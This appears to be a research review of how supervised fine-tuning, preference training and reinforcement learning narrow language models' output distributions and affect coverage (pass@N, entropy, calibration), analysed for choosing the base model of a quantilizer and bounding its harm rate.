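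Another experiment narrowed a pretrained model without changing its weights. Yang and colleagues let the pretrained Llama-3-70B write most of each response, but whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. These interventions came mostly near the start of the response, and the branching factor then fell quickly. The researchers take this as evidence that tuning steers a model onto low-entropy paths that pretraining had already created, through stylistic openings such as "Sure". This support is only suggestive, because the smaller model intervened exactly where the larger one was uncertain, which may directly lower the measured entropy.

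If the idea is right, much of the damage to coverage happens in the first few words. Suppose a pretrained model begins 5% of its responses with "Sure" and its tuned version begins 95% that way. All other openings together fall from 95% to 5%, so responses that depend on one of them become 19 times rarer on average, whatever follows the opening. Good answers that can begin with "Sure" become 19 times more likely. The change hurts a quantilizer only when the opening rules out the content it needs, as when the model cheerfully agrees where it should have objected.

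### Which stage does the narrowing

Most companies release only a pretrained model and a finished one, but the open OLMo-2 family and a public RLHF pipeline from the RLHFlow and OpenRLHF projects also include the checkpoints in between. Yang and colleagues measured both sets of checkpoints on story writing.

| Models | Fall in branching factor from SFT | Fall from preference training |
|---|---|---|
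| OLMo-2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% (DPO) |
| OLMo-2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% (DPO) |
| RLHFlow/OpenRLHF pipeline | 4.05 to 2.35 (42%) | 2.35 to 2.17 (8%; same for DPO and PPO) |

In the RLHFlow pipeline, SFT cuts the effective number of ten-token continuations about 230-fold, and DPO cuts it a further 2.2-fold. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, DPO narrows the outputs more than SFT does. A variant of DPO that repeatedly collects preferences on the model's latest outputs kept more of their variety.

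Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, reached a different ranking for OLMo 2 7B. They took 53 story prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with 50 human stories, and generated 50 stories per prompt from the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of five models. They began every generation with the first 20 tokens of a human story to keep the pretrained models on task. Diversity fell significantly with instruction tuning in all five models. One of their measures, the Vendi score, works like a count of distinct stories, from 1 when all 50 are alike to 50 when none are.

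They also compared the generated stories with the human ones as points in an embedding space, where texts with similar meaning lie close together. Precision is the share of generated stories that fall in the region the human stories occupy. Recall is the share of human stories that fall in the region the generated stories occupy, so it is closer to a measure of coverage. After instruction tuning, precision rose and recall fell. In the two OLMo models with intermediate checkpoints, both SFT and DPO reduced diversity, but DPO affected recall much more than SFT did. A final stage of reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks changed little.

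The two studies can both be right, because the branching factor measures uncertainty about the next token, while recall measures which kinds of story a model produces. SFT might remove much of the variation in wording while DPO removes more of the variation in content. Neither experiment establishes this, and the studies also differ in their prompts and sampling settings. A designer who uses the SFT checkpoint as a quantilizer's base avoids the narrowing that preference training would add, but the base may still be narrow.

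### The chat template as a trigger

The argument about templates is easier to test, because a designer can remove the template without changing the weights. Yun and colleagues prompted five tuned models on nine tasks, with the full chat template and with the bare instruction. The bare instruction gave more diverse outputs in 41 of the 45 combinations. When they asked a model 1,024 times for a random news item, the bare prompt produced headlines about sport, health and politics, among other topics, while the templated prompt produced almost only science headlines.

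One of the five, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, was tuned with SFT alone, and its outputs were also less diverse with the template. The average semantic distance between its completions of the same short story from the ROCStory dataset was 0.39 with the template and 0.56 without it. With the template on, its outputs were more diverse than those of the other four models on all six tasks that used this measure. This fits the view that later tuning stages add narrowing, though the five models also differ in their pretraining and tuning data.

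The researchers then removed the template in stages. Replacing its special markers with meaningless ones increased variety only modestly. Plain user and assistant labels without markers gave more variety, but still much less than the bare instruction. Switching at random among several chat formats also added little variety, so the shared dialogue structure seems to matter more than any particular markers.

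They also fine-tuned a pretrained Llama-3.2-3B, using only SFT, for three epochs on the same data with and without the template. The model trained and prompted without the template gave more diverse outputs on eight of the nine tasks. Mixing unformatted pretraining-style text into a third of the training data made little difference when they prompted with the template.

### Good answers that a small change in the prompt puts out of reach

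A designer may well add rules to a quantilizer's prompt, such as a ban on some kind of content or a required tone. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found in *One Token Away from Collapse* that even trivial rules can sharply reduce the quality of a tuned model's answers. They took 40 requests for explanations, advice or analysis and added an instruction to avoid commas, bullet points, the word "the" or something similar. Judge models compared the constrained answers with unconstrained ones. Seven instruction-tuned models lost between 14% and 48% of their rated comprehensiveness. Ten human raters ranked the severity of the losses for three of these models in the same order as the judge models. In a check of individual facts, constrained answers kept only half of the claims in the unconstrained ones.

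The effects on the pretrained versions of those three models were small and mixed, averaging +7%, −8% and −11%. The tuned models started from higher scores, so the percentages alone don't show which version scored higher under the constraints. The tuned Llama and Mistral models still scored higher than their pretrained versions, but the tuned Qwen model averaged 4.7 out of 10, against 6.2 for its pretrained version. These scores come from separate comparisons, so they allow only a rough ranking.

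The tuned models could still write good constrained answers. When they answered freely first and then rewrote the answer under the constraint, they kept between 59% and 96% of the original length, against 13% to 52% when they had to do both at once. Telling the tuned Qwen model only to skip its conversational opening, such as "Certainly!", reduced its comprehensiveness by 40%, which fits the idea that a few stylistic words lead into the model's full-length answers. All these models are finished releases, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training.

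The base probability a quantilizer uses for an action depends on the whole prompt, so a good answer can be common under one prompt and rare under another that differs by a single rule. The study drew only three samples per prompt, at a moderate temperature, so its results describe typical answers. A full-length answer without commas might still appear in a hundred draws.

### Evidence against a general loss

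Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) object in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* that per-token measures ignore length. Tuned models often write much longer responses, which can vary as much overall as shorter ones despite having fewer options at each step. They therefore measure the total entropy of a response, including the uncertainty about where it ends. They compared the pretrained and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story writing, with 100 prompts per task and 100 responses per prompt.

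The branching factor fell in all twelve pairings of model and task, by 6% to 82%. Total entropy fell in ten of them, by 27% to 97%, but in story writing it held steady for Qwen and rose by 29% for Gemma, from 692 to 892 nats. Gemma's branching factor on that task fell from 8.7 to 2.2, so these figures imply that its average story grew from about 330 tokens to about 1,120.

Their other main result is that, in a regression across tasks, prompts and models, the slope relating entropy per token to semantic diversity was nearly three times as steep for tuned models. The researchers conclude that tuned models convert uncertainty into meaningful variety more efficiently. The regression also predicts less diversity for tuned models than for pretrained ones at an average entropy rate and equal length. Tuned models nearly always had below-average entropy rates, where a steeper slope means less diversity,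 so the steeper slope widens this gap in most of the cases studied. The work is descriptive, as the researchers acknowledge, and does not measure response quality.

It weakens any claim that tuning reduces every kind of variety. Pretrained models often continued a story prompt only briefly, as if completing a fragment, so part of their higher entropy per token came from text that was not a story.

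Mahapatra (2026) goes further in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, arguing that alignment training does not cause the formulaic style of AI text. Mahapatra counted 24 features, such as headers, bullet points and the phrase "delve into", in 1,000 outputs from each model and divided each feature's rate by its rate in a corpus of human writing. Across four pairs of pretrained and instruction-tuned models, the differences were not statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.25).

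This is weak evidence of no effect. The average ratio fell by 14% in one pair but rose by 138%, 174% and 1,194% in the others, and a few features with enormous ratios make the test too noisy to detect even large changes. The features also record style, and a model that puts headers on every answer may still vary what it writes under them. Mahapatra's explanation is more useful than the test. Prompts that ask for an analysis or an explanation elicit the formal writing a model has learned, so a pretrained model given such prompts will sound more uniform than its training data as a whole. A fair comparison between checkpoints therefore has to use the same prompts.

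### Lost good answers and discarded rubbish

Entropy does not distinguish good answers from bad ones. If g is the good mass, a model's entropy over responses splits exactly into

$$H = H_2(g) + g\,H_{\text{good}} + (1-g)\,H_{\text{rest}},$$

where H₂(g) is the entropy of the split between good and other responses, and the remaining terms are the variety within each group. A pretrained model may have a large H because it can go wrong in thousands of ways. In the invented figures below, two tuned models lose the same amount of entropy, with opposite results for a quantilizer with q = 0.05 and a reliable score.

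| Model | Good mass g | Entropy among good responses | Entropy among the rest | Total entropy | Quantilizer succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.2 | 5 bits | 10 bits | 9.7 bits | 100% |
| Tuned on apt examples | 0.9 | 3 bits | 4 bits | 3.6 bits | 100% |
| Tuned on ill-suited examples | 0.001 | 3 bits | 3.6 bits | 3.6 bits | 2% |

Some measurements suggest that much of the lost entropy came from bad outputs. On the science and mathematics questions of the MMLU benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that the pretrained Llama-3-70B scored 78.0% with cautious sampling (temperature 0.6, p = 0.9) but only 63.5% when they sampled from its full distribution. The instruct version scored 78.5% and 75.9% respectively. The extra answers the pretrained model gave under full sampling were largely wrong, and cautious sampling could remove them without any tuning. Yang and colleagues note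 that a low branching factor may be desirable where a question has one right answer. In the story-writing results of Peeperkorn and colleagues, the rise in precision means that fewer stories fell outside the human range, but the fall in recall means that some kinds of human story dropped out.

In the SFT-only models of Yun and colleagues, single-draw accuracy also moved in both directions. Tuning and prompting with the template raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 26% to 39% but lowered it on the HumanEval coding problems from 26% to 16%. Without the template, the same tuned weights scored 24% on the mathematics and 30% on the coding, so the drop in coding accuracy came from the prompt format, not from lost ability.

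One of their tests comes close to a quantilizer's setting. They ran best-of-N sampling on 805 questions, with N up to 32 and a reward model as the score. The templated prompt gave less varied samples than the bare instruction but did better at every N. The bare instruction's greater variety did not make up for its lower average quality, at least as the reward model judged it. The model trained without a template did better still and was also more diverse than the templated one on most tasks, so good performance did not require the narrower distribution.

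None of these measures changes noticeably when a model loses a rare good answer. If tuning cuts a solution's probability from one in ten thousand to one in ten million, total entropy changes by about a thousandth of a bit, and the average score of a single draw changes by about a hundredth of a percentage point. A quantilizer with q = 0.0001 and a reliable score would go from returning that solution every time to returning it once in a thousand requests.

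## What repeated sampling shows about lost good answers

It takes many samples to tell whether a model has lost a rare good answer. Pass@N, the chance that at least one of N samples is correct, measures this directly and requires only a way to check answers, whereas the coverage profile of Chen, Huang and colleagues requires a target distribution. If the score is reliable, pass@N also roughly shows how well a quantilizer with q = 1/N would do on the same base.

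### Four epochs of supervised fine-tuning

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest test of what SFT does to pass@N in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3-8B with the ordinary cross-entropy loss on 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, training it to state the final answer without any working. After each of four epochs, they sampled answers to 500 held-out problems and checked them.

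| Epochs of SFT | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Single-draw accuracy, in the first column, rises with every epoch, while the figures in the last two columns fall. Judging by single-draw accuracy alone would therefore favor more training. After one epoch, all 256 draws fail on about 35% of the problems, and after four epochs they all fail on more than 55%. A repeat with Llama-3-70B gave much the same pattern, with pass@1 rising from 5.9% to 7.9% and pass@256 falling from 68.8% to 44.2%.

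The comparison starts after the first epoch and leaves out the pretrained model, so it measures what the model loses from further SFT. The first epoch may have widened or narrowed the model's coverage.

### Confident and wrong

On a single problem, pass@N rises whenever the good mass g rises, so pass@1 and pass@256 cannot move in opposite directions. If pass@1 goes up across a set of problems while pass@256 goes down, training must have raised g on some problems and lowered it on others.

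Chen, Raventós and colleagues illustrate this with two problems and two models. The first model gives the right answer to one problem with probability 1 and to the other with probability 0, so it scores 50% whether it gets one draw or a million. The second model gives the right answer to each problem with probability 0.1. It scores 10% on a single draw, overtakes the first model at seven draws, and approaches 100% as the draws increase. A quantilizer that scores answers perfectly does equally well with the two models at q = 0.2. Below that it does better with the second model, and at q = 0.1 it solves both problems every time with that model.

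They tested this account by measuring the probability that the fine-tuned model gave to its greedy-decoded answer. That probability rose over the four epochs, and by the end only a small fraction of the model's high-confidence answers were correct. Drawing more samples cannot help much when the model is confident and wrong, because most of them repeat the same wrong answer.

The researchers also prove that, if a model's likelier answers are right more often, the best probability to put on its top answer falls as the number of draws, N, grows. Suppose a model's first choice is right on 80% of problems and its second choice on the other 20%. The model should put all its probability on the first choice for a single draw, 80% for two draws, and about 52% for 17 draws. The rule for a quantilizer is simpler, since any probability above q on one answer is wasted.

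Easy training examples hurt the most. Near the start of the first epoch, a gradient step on unseen examples of any difficulty would have improved the test loss for pass@256. Near the end, a step on the second-easiest level no longer helped, and a step on the easiest level made the loss worse. The model had not seen these examples, so memorizing repeated examples cannot be the whole cause. Training on an easy example with a confident answer seems to make the model more confident elsewhere too. The team modified the loss so that it stops raising the probability of an example's answer once N draws are likely to include it.

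### Where the narrow and broad bases cross

With a perfect score and q = 1/N, a quantilizer's success rate on a problem, min(1, Ng), is between 1 and about 1.6 times pass@N. Each entry in the table therefore gives a range for the matching quantilizer's success rate.

With no selection (q = 1), the four-epoch model is the better base, at 7.4% against 4.4%. At q = 1/16, the quantilizer's success rate is between 30% and 47% on the one-epoch model and between 23% and 36% on the four-epoch model. The one-epoch model, which is the broader base, is probably ahead, but the ranges overlap, so the table does not prove it. At q = 1/256 the one-epoch model is ahead, with a success rate of at least 65.2% against at most 63.0% for the four-epoch model. The 63.0% upper bound holds because pass@4K is at least min(1, 256g) for every value of g, to within a rounding error.

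The curves for one and four epochs thus cross somewhere between N = 1 and N = 16. For a rough estimate, we can assume that g varies across problems according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves from 0 to 1. Fitting it to the first two columns puts the crossing between five and six draws for best-of-N, and near q = 0.2 for a quantilizer. This is mild selection, and a quantilizer that keeps the top tenth of its base would already do better with the model that does worse on a single draw. The crossing comes earlier with longer training. The two-epoch model is still ahead of the one-epoch model at 16 draws but behind at 256.

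The one-epoch model reaches 65.2% with 256 draws, a level the four-epoch model does not reach even with 4,000. A designer who used best-of-N on the narrower four-epoch model would need more than 15 times as many draws to match that result. The ceiling on harm, as a multiple of the base's own harm rate, would rise by the same factor.

### Written-out reasoning and lucky guesses

The effect was much weaker when the model learned to write out its reasoning before the answer, which is closer to how people use such models. Chen, Raventós and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained model on worked solutions. Between the first and third epochs, pass@1 rose from 4.3% to 9.0% and pass@64 from 51.2% to 61.7%. By the fifth epoch, pass@1 was 9.9% and pass@64 had fallen to 60.9%, a drop about as large as the measurement error. The model's confidence in its most common final answer also grew less than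 in the direct-answer setting. A model can reach the same answer by many routes and go wrong at many points, so its final answers may stay varied for longer.

Another of their tests shows a weakness in pass@N. They sampled the direct-answer models on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. From the first epoch to the fourth, pass@256 fell from 30.5% to 15.2%, and pass@4K fell from 80.5% to 35.8%. But every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would score about 23% on pass@256 and about 98% on pass@4K. The one-epoch model's pass@4K of 80.5% is therefore no evidence that it could solve the problems, and the four-epoch model's pass@256 of 15.2% means its guesses had become less varied than random ones.

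Lucky guesses may also account for some of the MATH results, since many of those answers are short numbers. A quantilizer benefits from such guesses when its score can verify answers. Most tasks people give an assistant have no such check, so varied guesses help little there.

### Reinforcement learning after SFT, and instead of it

Many recent models go through a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) compared running reinforcement learning directly on a pretrained model with running SFT first. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and tried both approaches from each checkpoint saved along the way. The SFT data had one worked solution per problem,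 and the test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

Reinforcement learning after SFT raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Without SFT, it raised both. The researchers suggest that a model that has already seen solutions to the training problems refines what it has, while a model that hasn't seen them has to explore. They conclude that SFT, not reinforcement learning itself, limits exploration.

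The researchers' results complicate this reading for the choice of a quantilizer's base. SFT alone raised pass@32 well above the pretrained model's level, so it did not reduce coverage on this task. Once the model had been pretrained on 10 billion tokens, the direct route also matched the other route on pass@8 and pass@32. It rose further because it started lower. On the harder MATH problems, the direct route lagged behind and caught up with SFT alone only after the researchers added 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the pretraining data.

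The variety of the SFT data mattered more. The dataset holds about 23 solutions per problem on average, and SFT alone on all of them beat both direct reinforcement learning and the two-stage route on pass@8 and pass@32. This agrees with the argument that training on a single reference per prompt takes probability away from equally good alternatives. But on six benchmarks unrelated to mathematics, SFT lowered scores by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, whether it used one solution per problem or many, while direct reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. Those are ordinary accuracy scores, so they don't measure how much less likely the good answers became.

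### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning of this kind reduces pass@k below the starting model's level. (The k here is the same as N in this section.) The evidence comes from a different kind of training than SFT, with a different reward than the human preferences behind RLHF. It applies directly only to quantilizers built on a reasoning-trained checkpoint, and to others by analogy.

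Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this training can lose good answers. They compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when k, the number of answers sampled per problem, was small, but the starting models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version at k = 128.

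In a controlled run, researchers trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on part of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. They then tested it on held-out Omni-MATH problems and on 500 problems from MATH.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
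| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Coverage fell by only about 5 points on Omni-MATH after 450 steps, while single-draw accuracy nearly tripled. The loss also took time to appear. In a comparison of six training algorithms, all six gave a higher pass@256 on MATH than the starting model did, and their scores on the held-out Omni-MATH problems were within about two points of the starting model's. For a quantilizer with q = 1/256, the choice between the starting model and the trained one would matter much less here than in the SFT experiment, where pass@256 fell by more than 20 points.

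Yue and colleagues also checked for lucky guesses. For the grade-school problems that a model rarely got right, they read every solution that ended in a correct answer. The starting model had solved 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one solution with sound reasoning. The trained model had also solved 25, and 23 of them had at least one such solution. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the starting model could solve 23. The trained model could solve 19, all of which the starting model could solve too.

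Raising the sampling temperature did not restore the trained model's ability to solve those problems. When the researchers raised it until the model's entropy matched the starting model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's. Training had therefore changed which answers the model favoured as well as how widely it spread its probability.

Training on a stronger model's solutions widened coverage instead. One model in the comparison had learned from long worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and its pass@k was above its pretrained parent's at every k. Like SFT, this is supervised training on example responses, so SFT's effect on a base evidently depends on what the examples contain.

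Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, suggested a way to reconcile the two camps. They pretrained small models (100 million parameters) on synthetic arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then applied reinforcement learning to problems of various lengths, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out guessing. On problems in the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42 percentage points when the training problems took 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model had mastered.

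On this account, reinforcement learning adds little coverage where the pretrained model can already find good answers by sampling, and adds some where those answers are rare but not absent. The results of both larger studies fit this. The grade-school problems were hard for a one-billion-parameter model, and its pass@32 rose. The starting models of Yue and colleagues had trained on far more mathematics. The studies also covered different ranges of k. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32, while the curves in Yue and colleagues' study often cross at a larger k.

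Answers can also be too rare to recover. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of pretraining data made up of simple two-operation problems set in a second kind of story. When those problems made up 0.1% of the data or none of it, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to the second kind of story. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems that needed 20 operations.

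Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why a problem that the model never solves stays unsolved. GRPO compares each attempt's score with the scores of the other attempts in its group. If every attempt fails, the scores are all the same, so each comparison gives zero and the problem has no effect on the model.

In each round of their remedy, they sample each training problem up to 256 times to find the ones at the edge of the model's ability, fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these, and then apply reinforcement learning to problems of suitable difficulty. Averaged over five models and three test sets, their method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning changed it by −0.5 points. The gain does not settle the dispute, because the teacher's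 solutions brought in material that the model did not have. Despite the small average change, ordinary reinforcement learning had large effects on individual models, raising pass@256 by about 14 points for Qwen3-8B and lowering it by about 15 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Instruction tuning does not always reduce coverage. In the same results, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B had a higher pass@256 than its pretrained version on all three test sets before any of this training.

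| Test set | Pretrained pass@256 | Instruction-tuned pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 53.3% |
| MATH (500 problems) | 94.1% | 95.4% |

Each AIME set has 30 problems, so the first gap is two problems and the second is eight. Lucky guesses could account for some of the second gap. Even so, these results give a designer who applies strong selection to a mathematical task no reason to prefer the pretrained model.

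### A perfect checker, and no measure of harm

All of these experiments use a checker that recognizes a correct answer whenever one appears, but a quantilizer's proxy utility is seldom that accurate. An inaccurate score hurts a broad base more than a narrow one, because with a broad base the score has to pick out one right answer among hundreds of wrong ones. Suppose the score accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, and ranks everything it accepts equally. On a problem with g = 1/256, a quantilizer with q = 1/256 would succeed 28% of the time, compared with every time with a perfect score. On a problem with g = 0.5, it would succeed 99% of the time. An imperfect score therefore moves the crossing point towards stronger selection, and with a bad enough score the curves may not cross at all. In the best-of-N test by Yun and colleagues, where a reward model did the scoring, the more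 varied samples did worse at every N up to 32.

The tasks are also unusual because mathematics problems and programming exercises have right or wrong answers, and most requests to an assistant do not. Almost any competent essay or piece of advice may be good enough, in which case g is large under either base and even weak selection finds a good response.

The models are small by current standards, from 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The SFT experiment used a single mathematics dataset rather than the mixed instructions used to train a general assistant. Several comparisons sampled at a temperature of 0.6, and Yue and colleagues added top-p sampling at 0.95. These settings make unlikely responses rarer or exclude them, so they may understate what a pretrained model could produce under plain sampling. The temperature is a compromise, because the pretrained models did worse at temperatures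 above 1.

None of the five studies measured harm. The four-epoch model of Chen, Raventós and colleagues lost about a third of its pass@256, but wrong answers to competition problems do little harm, so the experiment gives no harm rate to compare with that loss.

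## When the narrowed model's likelihoods mislead

You can run a quantilizer with samples and a ranking, without knowing any probabilities. The ceiling on harm, h/q, therefore holds even if the model's log-probabilities are wrong, provided that h is the harm rate of the model that produces the samples. A tester can estimate h by sampling responses and finding the fraction that are harmful.

A model's probability for a response is exactly how often the model gives that response on average, because the sampler uses the same probabilities. A response with probability 0.001 turns up about once in a thousand draws. But the same number may be badly wrong as an estimate of how often a trusted person would give that response, or of whether the response is correct, and fine-tuning can make it worse.

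Even as a frequency, the model's likelihood is exact only for the prompt, template and sampling rule that produced it. For example, if a token has a 1% probability at temperature 1 and only one alternative, lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts its probability to about 0.01%. Log-probabilities computed at temperature 1 would then overstate its frequency a hundredfold.

The forecast matters to a safety argument when the model stands in for trusted human behaviour, when a designer replaces top-q sampling with a KL penalty or importance weights, and when a tester uses log-probabilities to estimate harms too rare to count.

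### When the model stands in for people

An SFT model only approximates the trusted human distribution that Taylor suggested as a base. Let τ(a) be the trusted distribution's probability for an action and γ(a) the model's. Suppose that the model gives no harmful action more than k times its trusted probability, so that γ(a) ≤ kτ(a) wherever the harm c(a) is positive. Then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{k}{q}\sum_a \tau(a)\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{k\,h}{q},$$

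where h is now the harm rate of the trusted distribution. If people do harm 0.1% of the time and q = 0.05, a perfect imitation has a ceiling of 2%, and an imitation with k = 3 has a ceiling of 6%. To get back to 2%, the designer would have to raise q to 0.15.

The factor k is a worst case. The model's harm rate equals the trusted harm rate multiplied by a weighted average of γ(a)/τ(a), where each action's weight is its share of the trusted harm rate. This average is at most k. A designer who doesn't know which actions are harmful has to use the largest ratio over all actions, which is at least 1 because both sets of probabilities sum to one.

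Sharpening can raise k above 1. Suppose people answer a request in three styles, with the probabilities below, and the model has learned the same distribution but sharpened it by squaring each probability and rescaling them to sum to 1, as a temperature of 0.5 would.

| Style | People | Sharpened model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest | 0.50 | 0.66 | 1.32 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| Rarest | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.53 |

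Each style covers many texts. If 0.4% of the texts in the most common style contain a harmful command and no other texts do, sharpening raises the harm rate from 0.2% to 0.26%. At q = 0.05, the ceiling then rises from 4% to 5.3%. If the harmful texts are instead 1% of those in the rarest style, the harm rate falls from 0.2% to about 0.1%, and the ceiling falls from 4% to 2.1%. So sharpening reduces harms that people seldom commit and amplifies harms that are common practice, such as an insecure way of storing passwords that many programmers copy from one another.

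The increase is only a third here because the most common style already has half the probability. Where people's answers are more varied, k can be much larger. If the most common response has a probability of 1% and 9,900 others share the rest equally, the same sharpening raises the most common one to about 50%, a ratio of about 50. Small ratios also compound over a long text. If a model makes each token of a harmful 500-token text 1.01 times as likely as people do, it makes the whole text about 145 times as likely.

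Low training loss doesn't keep k small. The SFT loss rises when the model gives too little probability to things people write, whereas k grows when it gives too much to things they don't. Suppose people never take a certain action and the model takes it 0.5% of the time. The model's loss is only 0.005 nats above the minimum, but k is infinite. If that action scores highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.005 takes it every time. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar construction to show that a policy and the trusted policy can each have a small KL divergence from the same base, while the first policy's divergence from the trusted one is infinite.

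Only the argument from human behaviour fails in this example. The ceiling computed from the model's own harm rate is 0.5%/0.005, or 100%, so a tester who had sampled the model would have seen the danger.

### Entropy below the loss on human text

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, test whether models are entropy calibrated, meaning that a model's entropy over its own generations equals its log loss on human text. Both quantities are averages of −log p̂(y), with entropy taken over the model's outputs and log loss over people's, so they would be equal if the model matched people exactly. In the three-style example, people's entropy is 1.03 nats. The sharpened model has an entropy of 0.85 nats and a log loss of 1.09, so it is more certain than people are and predicts them less well than a model that matched them would.

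Cao and colleagues measured four families of pretrained models on continuations of Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems, and compared three of the families with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning generally lowered entropy and raised log loss, as lowering the temperature does. In the largest Qwen2.5 models, entropy fell below the log loss. The Llama 3 models were an exception. Tuning increased their calibration error in the other direction, but the researchers suspect a fault in the tokenizer configuration.

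Since tuning can change only the KL part of the log loss, any rise in the loss means the model has moved away from human text. The branching factor measures how uncertain a model is without comparing it to human text, so it can't be used to tell whether the model's certainty is justified. But the log loss test used encyclopedia entries, stories and code, not answers to requests, so a model trained to write in an assistant's voice could have a higher loss on Wikipedia and still match people's answers well.

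Pretrained models are poor stand-ins for people too, at least over long texts. Their entropy per token started near the log loss and then climbed above it as the text grew longer. Cao and colleagues' explanation is that a model sometimes generates a token it saw very few times in training, predicts poorly what should follow, and drifts into incoherence. Larger models were not much better on Wikipedia and stories. At the rate measured for recent models on these texts, cutting the error tenfold would take a model roughly fifty million times as large, though the error on code shrank considerably faster. A designer who chooses the pretrained checkpoint to stay close to human behaviour still gets a base that departs from it, though in a different way from the instruction-tuned model.

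Entropy calibration is weak evidence about k. A model that gives each of the three styles a probability of one third has an entropy of 1.10 nats and a log loss of 1.10 nats, whichever styles people prefer. It is perfectly calibrated by this measure, yet it gives the rarest style 1.67 times its human probability. The measure compares averages, so errors in different places can cancel.

Cao and colleagues also prove that a model's entropy can be corrected without raising its log loss. Their procedure adjusts each token's probability according to how much entropy the rest of the text would have if the model chose that token. They describe the procedure as impractical because it requires a separate predictor for every position and every possible token.

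### Confidence that rises without better answers

Some designers might want to use the model's own likelihood as all or part of the score, because they think a model is more often right when it is more confident. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested how well twelve confidence measures rank outputs by quality after SFT, using six models fine-tuned on English–Afrikaans translation, reading comprehension and grade-school mathematics. Across the 216 combinations of model, task and measure, the ranking got worse in 112 and better in 104. The change was statistically significant in 43 of the cases that got worse and 47 of those that got better. SFT therefore changes these measures a great deal but does not reliably damage them.

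The average log-probability of most outputs rose from epoch to epoch, whether or not the outputs had improved. With Llama-3.1-8B on reading comprehension, the model's confidence rose while the quality of its output fell on 51% of the test examples between the first epoch and the end of training, and the reverse happened on 12%. Part of the explanation may be that an output's probability rises when it resembles the training data. The study found small positive correlations between probability and resemblance on two of its three datasets. If so, a quantilizer that ranked responses by likelihood would tend to favour those most like the SFT examples, which would narrow its choice further. However, the study compared answers to different questions, while a quantilizer compares answers to the same question.

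*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. It normalized the probabilities of the answer options, then measured choice entropy and expected calibration error. Choice entropy runs from 0, when the model puts all its probability on one option, to 1, when it spreads its probability evenly. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bins of answers, grouped by the model's confidence. These are the results on MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional knowledge.

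| Model | Accuracy, pretrained → tuned | Choice entropy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8% → 71.7% | 0.43 → 0.13 | 4.4 → 21.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6% → 59.7% | 0.68 → 0.33 | 1.2 → 22.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1% → 68.4% | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.5 → 5.9 |

Entropy fell and calibration error rose in all nine pairings of model and benchmark. The researchers summarize this as higher confidence without a matching gain in accuracy. That is fair for the first two rows, but accuracy rose significantly in four of the nine pairings. The largest gain was Mistral's on a test of common sense, from 57.4% to 69.2%, though its calibration error on that test tripled.

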